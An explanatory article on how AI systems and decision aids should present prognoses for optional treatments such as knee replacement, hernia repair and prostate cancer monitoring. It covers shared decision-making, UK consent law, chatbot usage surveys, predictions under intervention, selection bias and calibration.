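# How AI systems should present a prognosis when treatment is optional

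## Optional treatment and what an AI forecast adds

A treatment is optional when a patient can reasonably accept, postpone or decline it. Much planned surgery is optional, and so are many long-term drugs. Anyone considering such a treatment needs at least two forecasts, one of what will probably happen with it and one of what will probably happen without it. Doctors have traditionally based these forecasts on experience and published averages. AI systems now make them too, often as a probability over a stated period, such as the chance of still being in pain a year after an operation.

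Suppose a woman of 68 has advanced osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease that wears away the joint's cartilage. Stairs hurt, she sleeps badly, and she looks after a husband who can no longer drive. She can have the joint replaced, wait a year before deciding, or manage without surgery through exercise, weight loss and painkillers. According to *Evidence reviews for the indicators for referral for possible joint replacement surgery* from NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England, a new joint can greatly improve pain, function and quality of life, but it is unclear which features of a patient predict that surgery will help. NICE's *Rationale and impact* reports that exercise also brings a clinically important benefit and is safer than other common treatments such as painkillers.

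In a Danish national survey, *Chronic pain after primary total and medial unicompartmental knee arthroplasty for osteoarthritis* (2025), 25% of patients had moderate to severe pain one year after total knee replacement. Yet 82% were satisfied or very satisfied, and 86% would still have had the operation if they could go back in time. If the same patients answered the questions about pain and about repeating their decision, at least 11% had moderate to severe pain and would still have chosen surgery, presumably because many of them had been worse off before.

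### Why the same forecast can support different choices

Knee replacement is a preference-sensitive decision: the best answer depends on how the patient values the possible outcomes. Decision theory has a compact way of writing this. The value of an option $a$ to a patient is

$$V(a)=\sum_o p(o\mid a)\,u(o)$$

where $p(o\mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ under that option and $u(o)$ is how good or bad this patient would find it. A forecast can supply the probabilities. The values have to come from the patient. A decision is preference-sensitive when values that reasonable people actually hold put different options on top.

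Made-up values show how this works. Borrow the Danish figure and say that surgery offers a 75% chance of a good knee, worth 100 points, and a 25% chance of lasting pain, worth 0. Surgery is then worth 75 points, less whatever the patient takes off for the operation and the months of recovery. A man who rates his present knee at 40 and takes off 10 for recovery should operate, since 65 beats 40. The woman with the dependent husband might rate her knee at 60 and take off 25, because nobody else can do the driving. For her surgery comes to 50, and she should wait. Both had the same forecast. (The sum is crude: it treats waiting as if nothing would change, and few people could put such numbers on their own knees.)

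In an emergency there is little time for any of this, and delay itself causes harm. Other decisions leave time but have one clearly best answer. Insulin for type 1 diabetes is an example, because people with almost any set of values would prefer it to going without. A competent adult may still refuse it, but the choice does not depend on fine differences in what people care about. Calling an operation "elective" means only that the hospital plans it in advance. Removal of a bowel cancer is often elective, though few patients would think of it as optional.

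Several common conditions resemble the knee:

- An unruptured brain aneurysm is a bulge in an artery wall, often a chance finding on a scan. Most never burst, but a burst one often kills or disables, and the repair can itself cause a stroke. The patient sets a risk now against a risk spread over decades.
- Low-risk prostate cancer usually grows slowly. In the British ProtecT trial of cancer confined to the prostate, about 3% of men had died of the disease after 15 years, whether the trial had assigned them to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. The treatments differ much more in what they do to continence and sexual function.
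- A groin hernia with few symptoms can wait. Robert Fitzgibbons and colleagues followed American men who did wait, and found fewer than 2 hernia emergencies per 1,000 men a year. About two-thirds of the men had the operation within ten years anyway, mostly because of pain, so "no surgery" often turned out to mean "surgery later". A hernia that strangulates, cutting off the blood supply to the bowel, is an emergency.

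### Shared decision-making and decision aids

Where values matter this much, the usual recommendation is shared decision-making. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which patient and professional first acknowledge that there is a choice to make. They then weigh the reasonable alternatives, discuss the consequences the patient cares about, and settle on a plan that fits the patient's informed preferences. Glyn Elwyn's three-talk model, a widely used version, begins with team talk, in which the clinician makes clear that there is a choice and offers to work through it with the patient. In option talk, they compare the benefits and harms of the alternatives. In decision talk, they work from the patient's preferences towards a choice.

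For the woman with the bad knee, team talk might be a single sentence in which the surgeon tells her that she does not have to have the operation. The surgeon could easily leave this out, because a referral to a surgeon already looks like a decision to operate. Her husband would come up in decision talk. HEXI's *Making decisions about knee replacement as an older person with multiple conditions*, a University of Oxford resource on patients' experiences, reports that older people with several illnesses may think about their support networks and their trust in the surgical team as well as about risks and benefits.

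A decision aid is a booklet, video, website or program that supports these conversations. It sets out the options, gives evidence about the benefits and risks of each, and helps people consider what matters most to them. The options include "doing nothing", according to *Decision support tools published*, a notice from ARMA, a British alliance of arthritis and musculoskeletal organisations. NHS England's *Why decision support tools?* says an aid should not tell people what to do, put one option ahead of the others, or replace a good conversation with a professional. NICE's *Decision support tool* (2024) on knee osteoarthritis is an official aid for exactly this patient.

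Decision aids differ a great deal. *Shared decision-making and patient decision aids in knee osteoarthritis* (Wang, Stefanski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies, 44 of which described an aid. Some aids are 40-minute videos with a booklet. Others project a patient's likely outcomes one, five and ten years ahead, both with different treatments and with none. One program, Annalisa, uses much the same formula as the one above, multiplying the user's preferences by the performance of up to 20 treatments. Another, which researchers later tested in Texas, combines AI estimates with patient education and questions about preferences.

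But a decision aid can mislead patients if its numbers are wrong. The Canadian *Patient Decision Making Tool for Knee OA*, from Alberta Bone and Joint, lists among the benefits of surgery that "all or almost all pain is gone within 6 months". That is hard to reconcile with a Danish survey in which a quarter of patients had moderate to severe pain at one year. A patient who read only the Canadian page would go into decision talk with the wrong probabilities, even if she had worked out her values carefully.

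### What the law says patients must hear

In Britain much of this is a legal duty. The leading case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician did not mention a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. This happened, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would.

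The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, asks for much the same in its 2020 guidance on consent, which lists taking no action among the options to discuss. However, in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) the Supreme Court held that the doctor, not the patient, uses professional judgment to decide which alternatives are reasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion would support that judgment.

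Neither British case concerned AI, but *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that legal analyses from Britain, the United States and Germany suggest existing ideas such as material risk can cover it. On that view, a surgeon would have to mention a forecasting tool when its role could matter to the patient's decision. Italy has gone further with Law 132 of 2025, which, as Di Palma and colleagues describe it, recognises a right to information about the use of AI in healthcare and leaves the decision to medical professionals. They read it together with Italy's 2017 consent law and conclude that a generic notice about technology would not be enough, and that the patient should learn what the system contributed to the proposal.

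### Three sources of AI forecasts

Some decision aids include a risk model, which turns facts about a patient, such as age, weight, other illnesses and current pain, into a probability or an expected score. One online tool in Wang and colleagues' review uses the answers to 20 questions to estimate how much pain and function would improve after a knee replacement. Patients usually see the output, either at home or with the clinician.

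The checks vary from aid to aid. Koliou and colleagues want every model to have a defined purpose, population, outcome and time horizon. They then want it tested on outside data, checked for calibration (whether the forecast probabilities match what happens) and evaluated separately for subgroups. They also report limited prospective evidence of better decisions. Only one of the 69 knee studies focused mainly on validating a decision aid. Other studies may have tested the models behind the aids, but patients can't easily find out.

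Some AI tests analyse scans, tissue samples or heart tracings and report their forecast as a laboratory or imaging result. ArteraAI Prostate, for example, analyses digital images of biopsy tissue to estimate the ten-year risks that prostate cancer will spread to distant parts of the body or kill the patient. Its intended patients include men who could choose active surveillance, which means regular monitoring with treatment held in reserve.

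The US medical device regulator, the FDA (2025), authorised the test for prescription use only. Makers of such tests must validate them on data not used in development, analyse relevant subgroups, and state on the label where the test may fail. The FDA's review describes a validation study of 886 patients, of whom 8.1% had distant spread within ten years. The figure was 28.1% in the test's high-risk category and 3.3% in its low-risk category. A pathologist approves the report and releases it to the ordering clinician, so the patient normally hears the result from a doctor. The company's submission contained no specific information on patients' perspectives, which is an important gap because the forecast may influence whether someone has surgery. The FDA (2026) has since cleared a related test for breast cancer.

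**Chatbots.** A general-purpose chatbot will discuss almost any treatment with anyone, and often only the patient sees the answer. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these chatbots don't go through the kind of pre-market review that medical devices do. Developers' own guardrails take the place of regulation.

Large language models do well enough on medical knowledge tests to pass the US licensing exam, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, warns that such scores do not translate into accurate performance in clinical settings. For joint replacement, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* cites one comparison in which raters judged 73.3% of ChatGPT's answers appropriate, the same share as for nurses. That is respectable, but answering common questions appropriately is very different from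 giving a tested probability for one woman's knee. Koliou and colleagues argue that a chatbot should explain an estimate from a validated model and never produce an individual probability of its own, because people can mistake fluent wording for evidence.

Patients can easily mix these sources. In a survey of US adults by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 41% of those who had used AI for health in the past year said they had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. A patient can therefore get a forecast from a regulated test first from the doctor and then again, reworded, from a chatbot.

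### How many patients ask chatbots, and about what

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for health, and KFF found that 32% had done so in the past year. In the Pew survey, 22% of adults said they use chatbots to get information about treatments, and 19% told KFF that they had used AI to understand and compare treatment options for their physical health. A later KFF poll (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

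KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a clinician. But Gallup's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that about 14 million American adults say they have skipped a healthcare visit after using AI. For some of them, the chatbot's forecast may be the only one they get.

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. General health information made up 40.7% of them, and the largest topic within that group, at 18.8%, was how particular treatments, medicines or procedures work. Another 8% of all the conversations were about conditions and their care, and of these, 18.5% concerned medicines and treatments and 12.2% concerned how conditions develop over time. Overall,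 roughly 9 in 100 health conversations were mainly about treatment, and about 1 in 100 were mainly about how conditions develop, the topic closest to prognosis. The second figure probably understates the interest in forecasts, because someone who asks how a knee replacement works may well be deciding whether to have one.

Some patients consult a chatbot just before they see a doctor. In an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits, Chen and colleagues gave randomly chosen outpatients at a large Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments, and 17% of those patients used it. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a four-week diary study of 25 patients, found people using chatbots to negotiate treatment decisions with their clinicians.

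### Two kinds of uncertainty

A forecast from any source leaves the patient uncertain in two ways. Suppose the woman with the bad knee hears that 25 in 100 people like her have moderate to severe pain a year after surgery. Even if that figure is exactly right, she cannot know whether she will be one of the 25. This is chance uncertainty, and more data about similar patients will not remove it. She also cannot be sure that 25 is the right number for her, which is model uncertainty. The prostate test provides a clear example. Among men in its low-risk category, the estimated ten-year risk of distant spread was 9.0% for African American patients and 2.9% for everyone else, and the FDA cautions that the study included only 72 African American patients. An African American man with a low-risk result therefore has reason to doubt that the overall low-risk figure of 3.3% applies to him, but the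 study included too few men like him to provide a reliable alternative.

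## Listing the options and forecasting each one

A forecast for an operation is of little use to a patient who doesn't know what else she could do. In the formula for the value of an option, each option has its own probabilities, and an option that nobody mentions gets none. Suppose a surgeon tells the woman with the bad knee that surgery offers a 75% chance of a good result. The figure may be exactly right and she may still choose badly, because she compares it with going on as she is. She could also have had a course of supervised exercise and another look at surgery after six months. A more precise forecast for surgery would not correct that mistake, so an AI system should set out the options before it gives any number. (Chatbots have a further problem, since they may lean towards or away from intervention before the patient has stated any preference.)

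### A missing option and a missing forecast

*Patient Information and Surgery Decisions* (Cornaglia, Iaria and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that estimated the effect of each of these gaps. The researchers asked 1,877 UK residents aged 50 or over to imagine being Sam, a 76-year-old with heart disease, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and depression. Sam's hip had been getting worse for five years, and some physiotherapy had helped only a little. In a simulated consultation, a surgeon explained hip replacement and its complications in the general, rather reassuring terms usual in the NHS.

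The researchers then randomised the information and the options participants received, independently of each other. About half the participants also received forecasts, based on English hospital records, of three outcomes of surgery for someone like Sam: a longer than average hospital stay, readmission within six months, and death within 90 days. About half could choose only between surgery and care under a GP, which meant painkillers and an exercise programme, while the rest had a third option, physiotherapy with a chance to reconsider surgery after six months. This made four groups of 447 to 481 people. Before choosing, everyone estimated how many of 100 patients like Sam would have each outcome.

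| Share choosing surgery | Surgery or GP care | Surgery, GP care or physiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard information | 89% | 79% |
| Standard information plus forecasts | 83% | 77% |

Forecasts lowered the share choosing surgery by 6 percentage points when physiotherapy was not listed as an option. When it was listed, the drop was 2 points, which could be due to chance. Adding physiotherapy to the list had a larger effect, lowering the share choosing surgery by 10 points among people who saw no forecasts.

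When physiotherapy was available, about 3% of people chose GP care, compared with 17% to 21% who chose physiotherapy. GP care already included exercise, so the two options may have differed less in content than in how much they sounded like treatment. Cornaglia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people saw non-surgical options as inaction unless someone presented them as active treatment. But the physiotherapy option also came with a date for reconsidering surgery, which GP care did not. That could also explain the preference, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

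To compare the cost of a missing option with the cost of wrong beliefs, the researchers needed a common unit, and they used weeks of waiting. They randomly varied the waiting times for surgery and physiotherapy between 1 and 21 weeks and measured how far a longer wait put people off. In the model they fitted to the choices, one extra percentage point of expected readmission risk deterred people from surgery about as much as one extra week of waiting. The loss from leaving an option off the list is then

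$$\text{loss in weeks}=\frac{\ln D(\text{full list})-\ln D(\text{short list})}{|\alpha|}$$

where $\alpha$ is the effect of one week's wait on an option's appeal, and $D$ combines the appeal of all the options on a list. The total loss came to 5.0 weeks per person. Leaving out physiotherapy accounted for 4.1 of those weeks, or about four-fifths, and wrong beliefs about surgery for 0.9.

An extra option can never lower $D$, so a model of this kind was bound to show some loss from leaving one out, and only the size of the loss is informative. That size is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the total of 2.7 to 13.6 weeks. The four-fifths share could also be very different for another operation, or for the same operation with a less attractive alternative. The comparison of choices in the table does not depend on the model, and it also shows a larger effect from the extra option than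 from the forecasts.

### Why the forecasts made some beliefs worse

People who saw only the standard information underestimated the chance of a long stay by 10 percentage points on average. They overestimated readmission and death by about 4 points each. The forecasts pushed all three estimates up:

| Average error, in percentage points | Without forecasts | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Long hospital stay | −10.0 | −3.8 |
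| Readmission within 6 months | +4.2 | +12.4 |
| Death within 90 days | +4.0 | +5.3 |

The way the researchers presented the numbers probably explains this. Participants saw the average patient's risk and how far Sam's risk exceeded it in relative terms, so they had to work out Sam's own risk themselves. Many probably concluded that Sam was a high-risk patient and raised every estimate, which improves accuracy only for estimates that start too low. On balance, the forecasts increased the loss from wrong beliefs by about 0.45 weeks. People with degrees lost roughly half a week less than people without degrees.

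At the end, the researchers showed everyone Sam's actual probabilities and let them choose again. Only 158 of the 1,877 changed their choice. Either most people's choices did not depend on the errors, or they did not want to revise a decision they had just made.

This is not a good reason to withhold forecasts. The experiment tested one awkward presentation, and a system that can calculate Sam's risk can show it. But the result does mean that developers cannot assume an accurate forecast will give patients accurate beliefs.

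The experiment has other limits. Sam was imaginary, and although 41% of the participants had arthritis, none was waiting for major surgery. The researchers ran it in May 2021 and asked people to picture a time after the pandemic. About three-quarters of the responses came through Facebook, 86% of the participants were women and 93% were white British. No group saw the average patient's figures alone, so people may have reacted to seeing any numbers about death and readmission rather than to the forecasts for Sam. All three forecasts concerned possible harms of surgery. Participants got no figure for the chance that surgery would relieve Sam's pain, and no figures for the outcomes of physiotherapy or GP care.

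### Waiting as a planned option

The alternatives to an operation also need forecasts, including waiting, which is easy to overlook because it looks like doing nothing. A patient who waits needs to know how her symptoms are likely to develop, how likely she is to have the operation later anyway, and what harm the delay could do, including whether a later operation would work less well. She also needs a review date, when someone will reassess her and update the forecast.

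For groin hernias, trials can supply most of these forecasts. In *Watchful waiting vs repair of inguinal hernia in minimally symptomatic men* (2006), Fitzgibbons, Giobbie-Hurder and colleagues randomly assigned 720 men to an operation or to waiting with regular check-ups. After two years, pain was limiting the activities of 5.1% of the men assigned to wait and 2.2% of those assigned to surgery, a difference that chance could easily explain. Emergencies were rare. Complications were about as common in men who had the operation after waiting as in men who had it straight away, so delay did not seem to make surgery more dangerous.

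Over a longer period, the chance of later surgery becomes the most important part of the forecast. *Watchful waiting to surgery in men* (Yeow, Aiolfi and colleagues, 2024) pooled three trials with 592 men who had started by waiting. Of these, 28.7% had the operation within one year, 51.5% within five and 70.6% within ten.

These figures also show why a review date matters. A man who starts waiting today has about a 71% chance of surgery within ten years. If he gets through the first year without it, he belongs to the remaining 71.3%, and his chance of surgery by year ten is

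$$\frac{70.6-28.7}{100-28.7}\approx 59\%.$$

After the first year, about 9% of the men still waiting have the operation each year. The rate is different in the first year, perhaps because some men had wanted surgery all along or already had worsening pain. Without updates, a forecast would be out of date within a year, even if the hernia had not changed.

The chance of later surgery also varies with symptoms at the start. *Twelve-year outcomes of watchful waiting versus surgery* (Van den Dop, Van Egmond and colleagues), on a Dutch trial of men aged 50 or over, estimated that 71.7% of men in the waiting group with mild symptoms had surgery within 12 years, compared with 60.4% of those with none. Half of the men with mild symptoms had switched to surgery after two years, compared with six years for half of the men without symptoms.

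The Dutch results also support waiting less than the American ones do. After 12 years, 37.7% of the men assigned to wait expressed regret, compared with 18.0% of those assigned to surgery, and the waiting group had more pain or discomfort. However, the researchers reached only 200 of the 488 men by telephone, and those who answered may not be typical. Quality of life did not differ between the groups. The hernia became trapped in 10 of 255 waiting men, or 3.9%. The trial's first report, *Watchful Waiting Versus Surgery of Mildly Symptomatic or Asymptomatic Inguinal Hernia* (de Goede, Wijsmuller and colleagues, 2017), could not rule out a relevant advantage for surgery but still concluded that waiting was a reasonable alternative. Pain scores differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3, according to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch. After about three years, six waiting men had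 needed emergency surgery, and none of them lost any bowel.

If a chatbot tells a man with a mild hernia only that waiting is safe, its forecast is true but incomplete, because he will probably have the operation within ten years.

### What monitoring meant in ProtecT

For prostate cancer, waiting involves more and delay can do more serious harm. In the ProtecT trial, Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) followed 1,643 men for a median of 15 years. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues) reports the same men's answers about continence, sex and bowel function.

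| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from prostate cancer, median 15 years | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Spread of the cancer (metastases), median 15 years | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Pads for urinary leakage, years 7 to 12 | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Erections sufficient for intercourse, year 7 | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Faecal leakage, year 12 | 6% | 6% | 12% |

The difference in deaths between the groups could be due to chance, but monitoring roughly doubled the risk of metastases, and surgery made men about twice as likely to need incontinence pads. Men who were monitored had better erections at first, but by year 12 erectile function was similarly low in all three groups.

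Monitoring in ProtecT followed a definite plan. Staff measured each man's PSA, a protein in the blood that often rises as prostate cancer grows, every three months in the first year and every 6 to 12 months after that. A rise of at least 50% within 12 months, or any concern from the man or his doctor, led to a review. *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety* reports that staff also told the men that the cancer might progress undetected and the chance of a cure might pass. About 30% of the monitored men had surgery or radiotherapy within three years, 55% within ten and 61% within 15. At the end of follow-up, 24% were alive and had never had any treatment for the cancer.

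Many of the early switches happened without evidence that the cancer had progressed. Hamdy and colleagues think this probably reflected the patient's or the doctor's anxiety. If so, a man's chance of later treatment depends partly on how well he can live with an untreated cancer. No model can predict that from a biopsy image, so it is something to ask him about.

The ProtecT figures are also becoming dated. More than a third of the men had intermediate-risk or high-risk disease by newer criteria, and their doctors did not have today's MRI scans to guide biopsies. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a 2026 review, therefore cautions against applying the results directly to men with confirmed low-risk cancer. An AI system that quotes 9.4% to such a man should tell him which men the figure came from.

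### Prediction under intervention

The 3.1% death rate in the monitoring group is the rate among men who began with monitoring, most of whom later had surgery or radiotherapy. It is easily mistaken for the death rate of untreated prostate cancer. It is the right number for a man choosing today because he can also switch to treatment later, and the forecast should cover that whole plan.

Statisticians call a forecast of this type a prediction under intervention: an estimate of what would happen to the same person under a named option. *Counterfactual prediction* and *causal prediction* are other names for it, according to *Prediction under interventions* (2023). Most medical prediction models do something else. They estimate

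$$P(Y=1\mid X=x),$$

which is how often people with features $x$ have the outcome $Y$, given whatever treatments they happened to receive. A prediction under intervention estimates

$$P(Y^{a}=1\mid X=x),$$

which is how often those people would have the outcome if all of them followed option $a$.

Suppose 80 in 100 people like the woman with the bad knee improve after surgery, and 45 in 100 similar people improve without it. The forecast gain from surgery is then 35 in 100. If 60% of these people have had the operation, an ordinary model trained on all of them would forecast a 66% chance of improvement, because 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 45 = 66. That figure could be perfectly calibrated, but it is a weighted average of her chances with and without surgery, so she can't use it to choose between them.

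Giving only the 80 is a different mistake, because patients would naturally credit the operation with all 80 improvements, when 45 in 100 would have improved anyway. The AI knee tool tested in Texas learned only from people who had had the operation, so it could estimate a patient's chance of improving with the operation but not without it. The Danish survey of knee patients has the same limit, since everyone in it had a new knee.

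The 45, the forecast without surgery, is hard to estimate because once a patient has had the operation, nobody can observe how she would have done without it. The estimate has to come from other people, who may differ from her in ways that affect the outcome.

### How selection distorts the gain

Neither surgeons nor patients decide on surgery at random. We can see how this affects the forecast by splitting the people in the example into two equal groups, one fitter and one frailer.

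| | Improve with surgery | Improve without surgery | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitter half | 90 in 100 | 55 in 100 | 35 |
| Frailer half | 70 in 100 | 35 in 100 | 35 |
| Everyone | 80 in 100 | 45 in 100 | 35 |

The true gain from surgery is 35 more people improving in every 100, for fitter and frailer people alike. But suppose surgeons operate on 80% of the fitter people and 20% of the frailer ones. Of every 100 people who have surgery, 80 are then fitter and 20 frailer, and 86 improve (72 + 14). Of every 100 who don't have surgery, 20 are fitter and 80 frailer, and 39 improve (11 + 28). Anyone who uses the hospital's records to compare people who had surgery with those who didn't will find a gain of 47.

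The extra 12 has nothing to do with the operation. Without surgery, 51 in 100 of the people who had it would still have improved, because most of them were fit to begin with. So

$$86-39=(86-51)+(51-39)=35+12.$$

Frail patients get the least accurate forecasts from a model that has no information about fitness. It will forecast an 86% chance of improvement after surgery for a frail patient whose real chance is 70%.

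The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. If surgeons gave priority to the frailer people in the same proportions, 74 in 100 would improve with surgery and 51 in 100 without it, so the gain would appear to be 23 in 100. Even ten million records selected in this way would give the same wrong answer, with a narrower margin of error.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Selection of this kind happens before anyone builds a model, but once doctors use the model, its forecasts can also affect who gets treated, and so change the outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour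 is growing, and keeps radiotherapy for the patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most from it.

An invented example shows why the usual checks can miss this. Suppose that 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of patients with fast tumours survive six months with radiotherapy, compared with 58% and 20% without it. Everyone had radiotherapy before the model was introduced, but afterwards only patients with slow tumours have it. Six-month survival stays at 60% for them and falls from 40% to 20% for patients with fast tumours.

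Meanwhile the model seems to have improved. The AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. If the two groups are the same size, the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because withholding treatment has widened the gap in survival between the groups.

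Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps everyone and doctors reserve it for patients with good forecasts, the model's discrimination (AUROC) will stay the same or rise once it is in use. AUROC can therefore rise whether patients are harmed, because some lose a treatment everyone used to get, or helped, because some gain a treatment nobody used to get. In their simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUROC under ordinary treatment effects. A helpful model's AUROC can also fall. If doctors treat the people a model identifies as at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have heart attacks and the model's discrimination gets worse, so a hospital that judged it by AUROC alone might withdraw it.

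A calibration check would catch the error in the radiotherapy example, since the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. The new model would forecast 20%, which would make the case for withholding radiotherapy look even stronger. The paper also proves that if a model of this type is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it was useless for deciding treatment, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment made no difference.

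These proofs use a simplified model with one yes-or-no feature, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and now follow a fixed threshold. Real clinics are more complicated, and a forecast that a patient discusses with a surgeon affects treatment less than a threshold does. But the same problem could occur in joint replacement. In the knee example, a hospital short of operating time might accept only patients with a forecast above 75%. It would turn away the frailer half, whose chance of improvement would fall from 70% to 35%, and its records would then seem to confirm that frail people do badly.

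Feedback loops can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose forecast survival is below 10%. If ECMO improves, nobody finds out whether it could now save these patients, because none of them receives it.

### What trials and causal methods can repair

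The most direct fix is to forecast the outcome of each option. If the cancer centre's model had forecast 60% with radiotherapy and 58% without it for slow tumours, and 40% and 20% for fast ones, the staff would have seen at once who stood to gain from radiotherapy. Such a model can also stay accurate when it changes who gets which treatment. Its forecast for surgery remains right for people who have surgery, even if their number changes, provided that the model includes the factors that now determine who has it. *From algorithms to action* (2022) warns that high accuracy in a validation study does not imply value for treatment decisions, and suggests that accurate predictions under intervention may matter most for shared decision-making.

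Randomised trials are the best source for these forecasts. When chance decides who has surgery, fitter and frailer people end up in both groups in similar proportions, so comparing the groups in the knee example would give the correct 80 and 45. But some people don't stick to their assigned treatment, which tends to shrink the measured difference between having the operation and not having it. In the American hernia trial, 17% of the men assigned to surgery ended up waiting and 23% of those assigned to wait had surgery. Most trials are also too small to show how the gain varies between types of patient.

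*A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) found two broad ways round this. One is to build a prediction model from ordinary records and add the treatment's effect from trials. In the knee example, a trial would show that surgery raises the chance of improvement from 45% to 80%, which multiplies the odds (the chance of improving divided by the chance of not improving) by about 4.9. A man with a 70% chance of improving without surgery has odds of 2.33. Surgery would raise his odds to about 11.4, or a 92% chance. His gain is 22 in 100, well below the average of 35. This is a simple way to get personal forecasts from average results, but it assumes that surgery multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount, and the records must still provide a sound forecast for people who don't have surgery.

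The other way is to estimate everything from the records with causal methods. In the simplest version, the analyst compares people who had surgery with people who did not, separately for fitter and frailer patients. That recovers the true gain of 35 in each group. Such methods need stronger assumptions than ordinary prediction, as *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) points out. The most important assumption is that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If a surgeon turned a woman down after seeing her struggle out of a chair but didn't record it, ordinary adjustment cannot correct for it. The records must also include similar patients who took each option. If no one over 85 in the database had surgery, a forecast of surgery's outcome for someone that age is a guess based on younger people.

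For models already in use, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. Patients whose doctors treated them despite a poor forecast are especially informative because their outcomes show whether the forecast was right. These methods don't establish whether using a model benefits patients. To test that, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which only some clinicians get the model and researchers compare outcomes for all their patients.

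A patient who plans to wait will need a new forecast at each review. *Risk-based decision making* (2023) notes that doctors and patients often defer or revisit decisions, and argues for models that can forecast each option at any point where they might decide. Rerunning the first model can count a treatment's benefit twice. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure and therefore the risk of a stroke. At the first visit, the model estimates the patient's risk from her high blood pressure, then subtracts the drug's expected benefit. By the second visit, the drug has lowered her blood pressure, so the model estimates a lower risk and then subtracts the drug's benefit again.

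*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes a method that avoids this double counting. It keeps factors such as blood pressure at the level they would have had without the treatment, and applies the treatment's effect once. In the records of 4 million UK patients, a simpler method gave inconsistent forecasts over time for blood pressure treatment, and the new one removed the inconsistency without losing discrimination. The same error could affect the forecast for the woman with the bad knee at her six-month review. If the exercise programme had lowered her pain score, and a model treated the lower score as a sign of milder disease and then subtracted the benefit of exercise again, further waiting would look better than it is.

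## Checking whether the forecast holds for this patient

Suppose a tool tells the woman with the bad knee that she has an 80% chance of improving with surgery and a 45% chance without it. Either forecast could be wrong for her. Five questions, in this order, help to find out:

1. Has anyone tested the model on patients from somewhere else?
2. Did its probabilities match what happened to them?
3. Does this patient resemble the people the model learned from?
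4. Is any important information about her missing?
5. Is the outcome one she cares about?

The developer or the hospital should settle the first two questions before anyone uses the tool. The next two come up again with every patient, and only the patient can answer the last.

### Discrimination and calibration

A test on new patients should measure both discrimination, usually as an AUROC, and calibration. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* cites a model that forecast which patients would gain a worthwhile improvement in physical function from a knee replacement. Its AUROC was 0.77, so 77% of the time it would rank a randomly chosen patient who improved above one who did not. Tossing a coin would score 0.5. (A simple cut-off on the patient's score before surgery reached 0.74, so machine learning added very little.)

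A model with forecast $\hat p$ is calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat p(X)=p)=p,$$

so that of the people told 80%, 80 in 100 improve.

A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose every forecast from the knee model is 15 percentage points too high, so that only 65 in 100 of the people told 80% improve. Subtracting 15 points from every forecast would correct this without changing how patients rank, so the AUROC would stay at 0.77. But the error can change a patient's decision. Suppose she rates her present knee at 60 points and takes off 10 for recovery. If she believed the 80% forecast, she would value surgery at 70 (80 minus 10) and have the operation. At the true 65%, surgery is worth only 55, less than her present knee, so she should wait.

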